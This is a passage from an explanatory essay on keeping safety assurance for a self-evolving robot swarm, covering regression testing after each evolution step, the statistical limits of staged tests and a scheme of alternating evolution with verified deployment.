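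Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests, as some military rules already require after a change, as well as check the skill that the swarm has just improved. They should start with rare situations, where selection has had the least chance to preserve skills. If the score used for selection included staged encounters, such as with a dummy that an operator rolls into the yard each day, it would keep some selection on avoidance. These encounters would also test avoidance, but thirty without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in ten, and only for the controllers that met the dummy.

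Research on assurance after deployment mostly assumes far fewer changes than the yard's 2,400 a day. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses the term "evolution-time assurance" for preserving or restoring assurance after somebody modifies a system, for example by updating it, adding features or reconfiguring it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) argues that systems that learn must be verified as they evolve, as well as when they are first deployed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still finds many open research problems in verifying learned behaviour.

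An owner who can interrupt the swarm could have it alternate between evolving and working, as the army could with its drones between missions. After a day of evolution, testers would copy all fifty controllers, rerun every old test on that exact mixture in simulation, and either approve it or go back to the last mixture that passed. Running 3,000 ten-minute trials for each of twenty requirements would take 10,000 simulated hours, which an Xpuck's processor could finish in less than two days.
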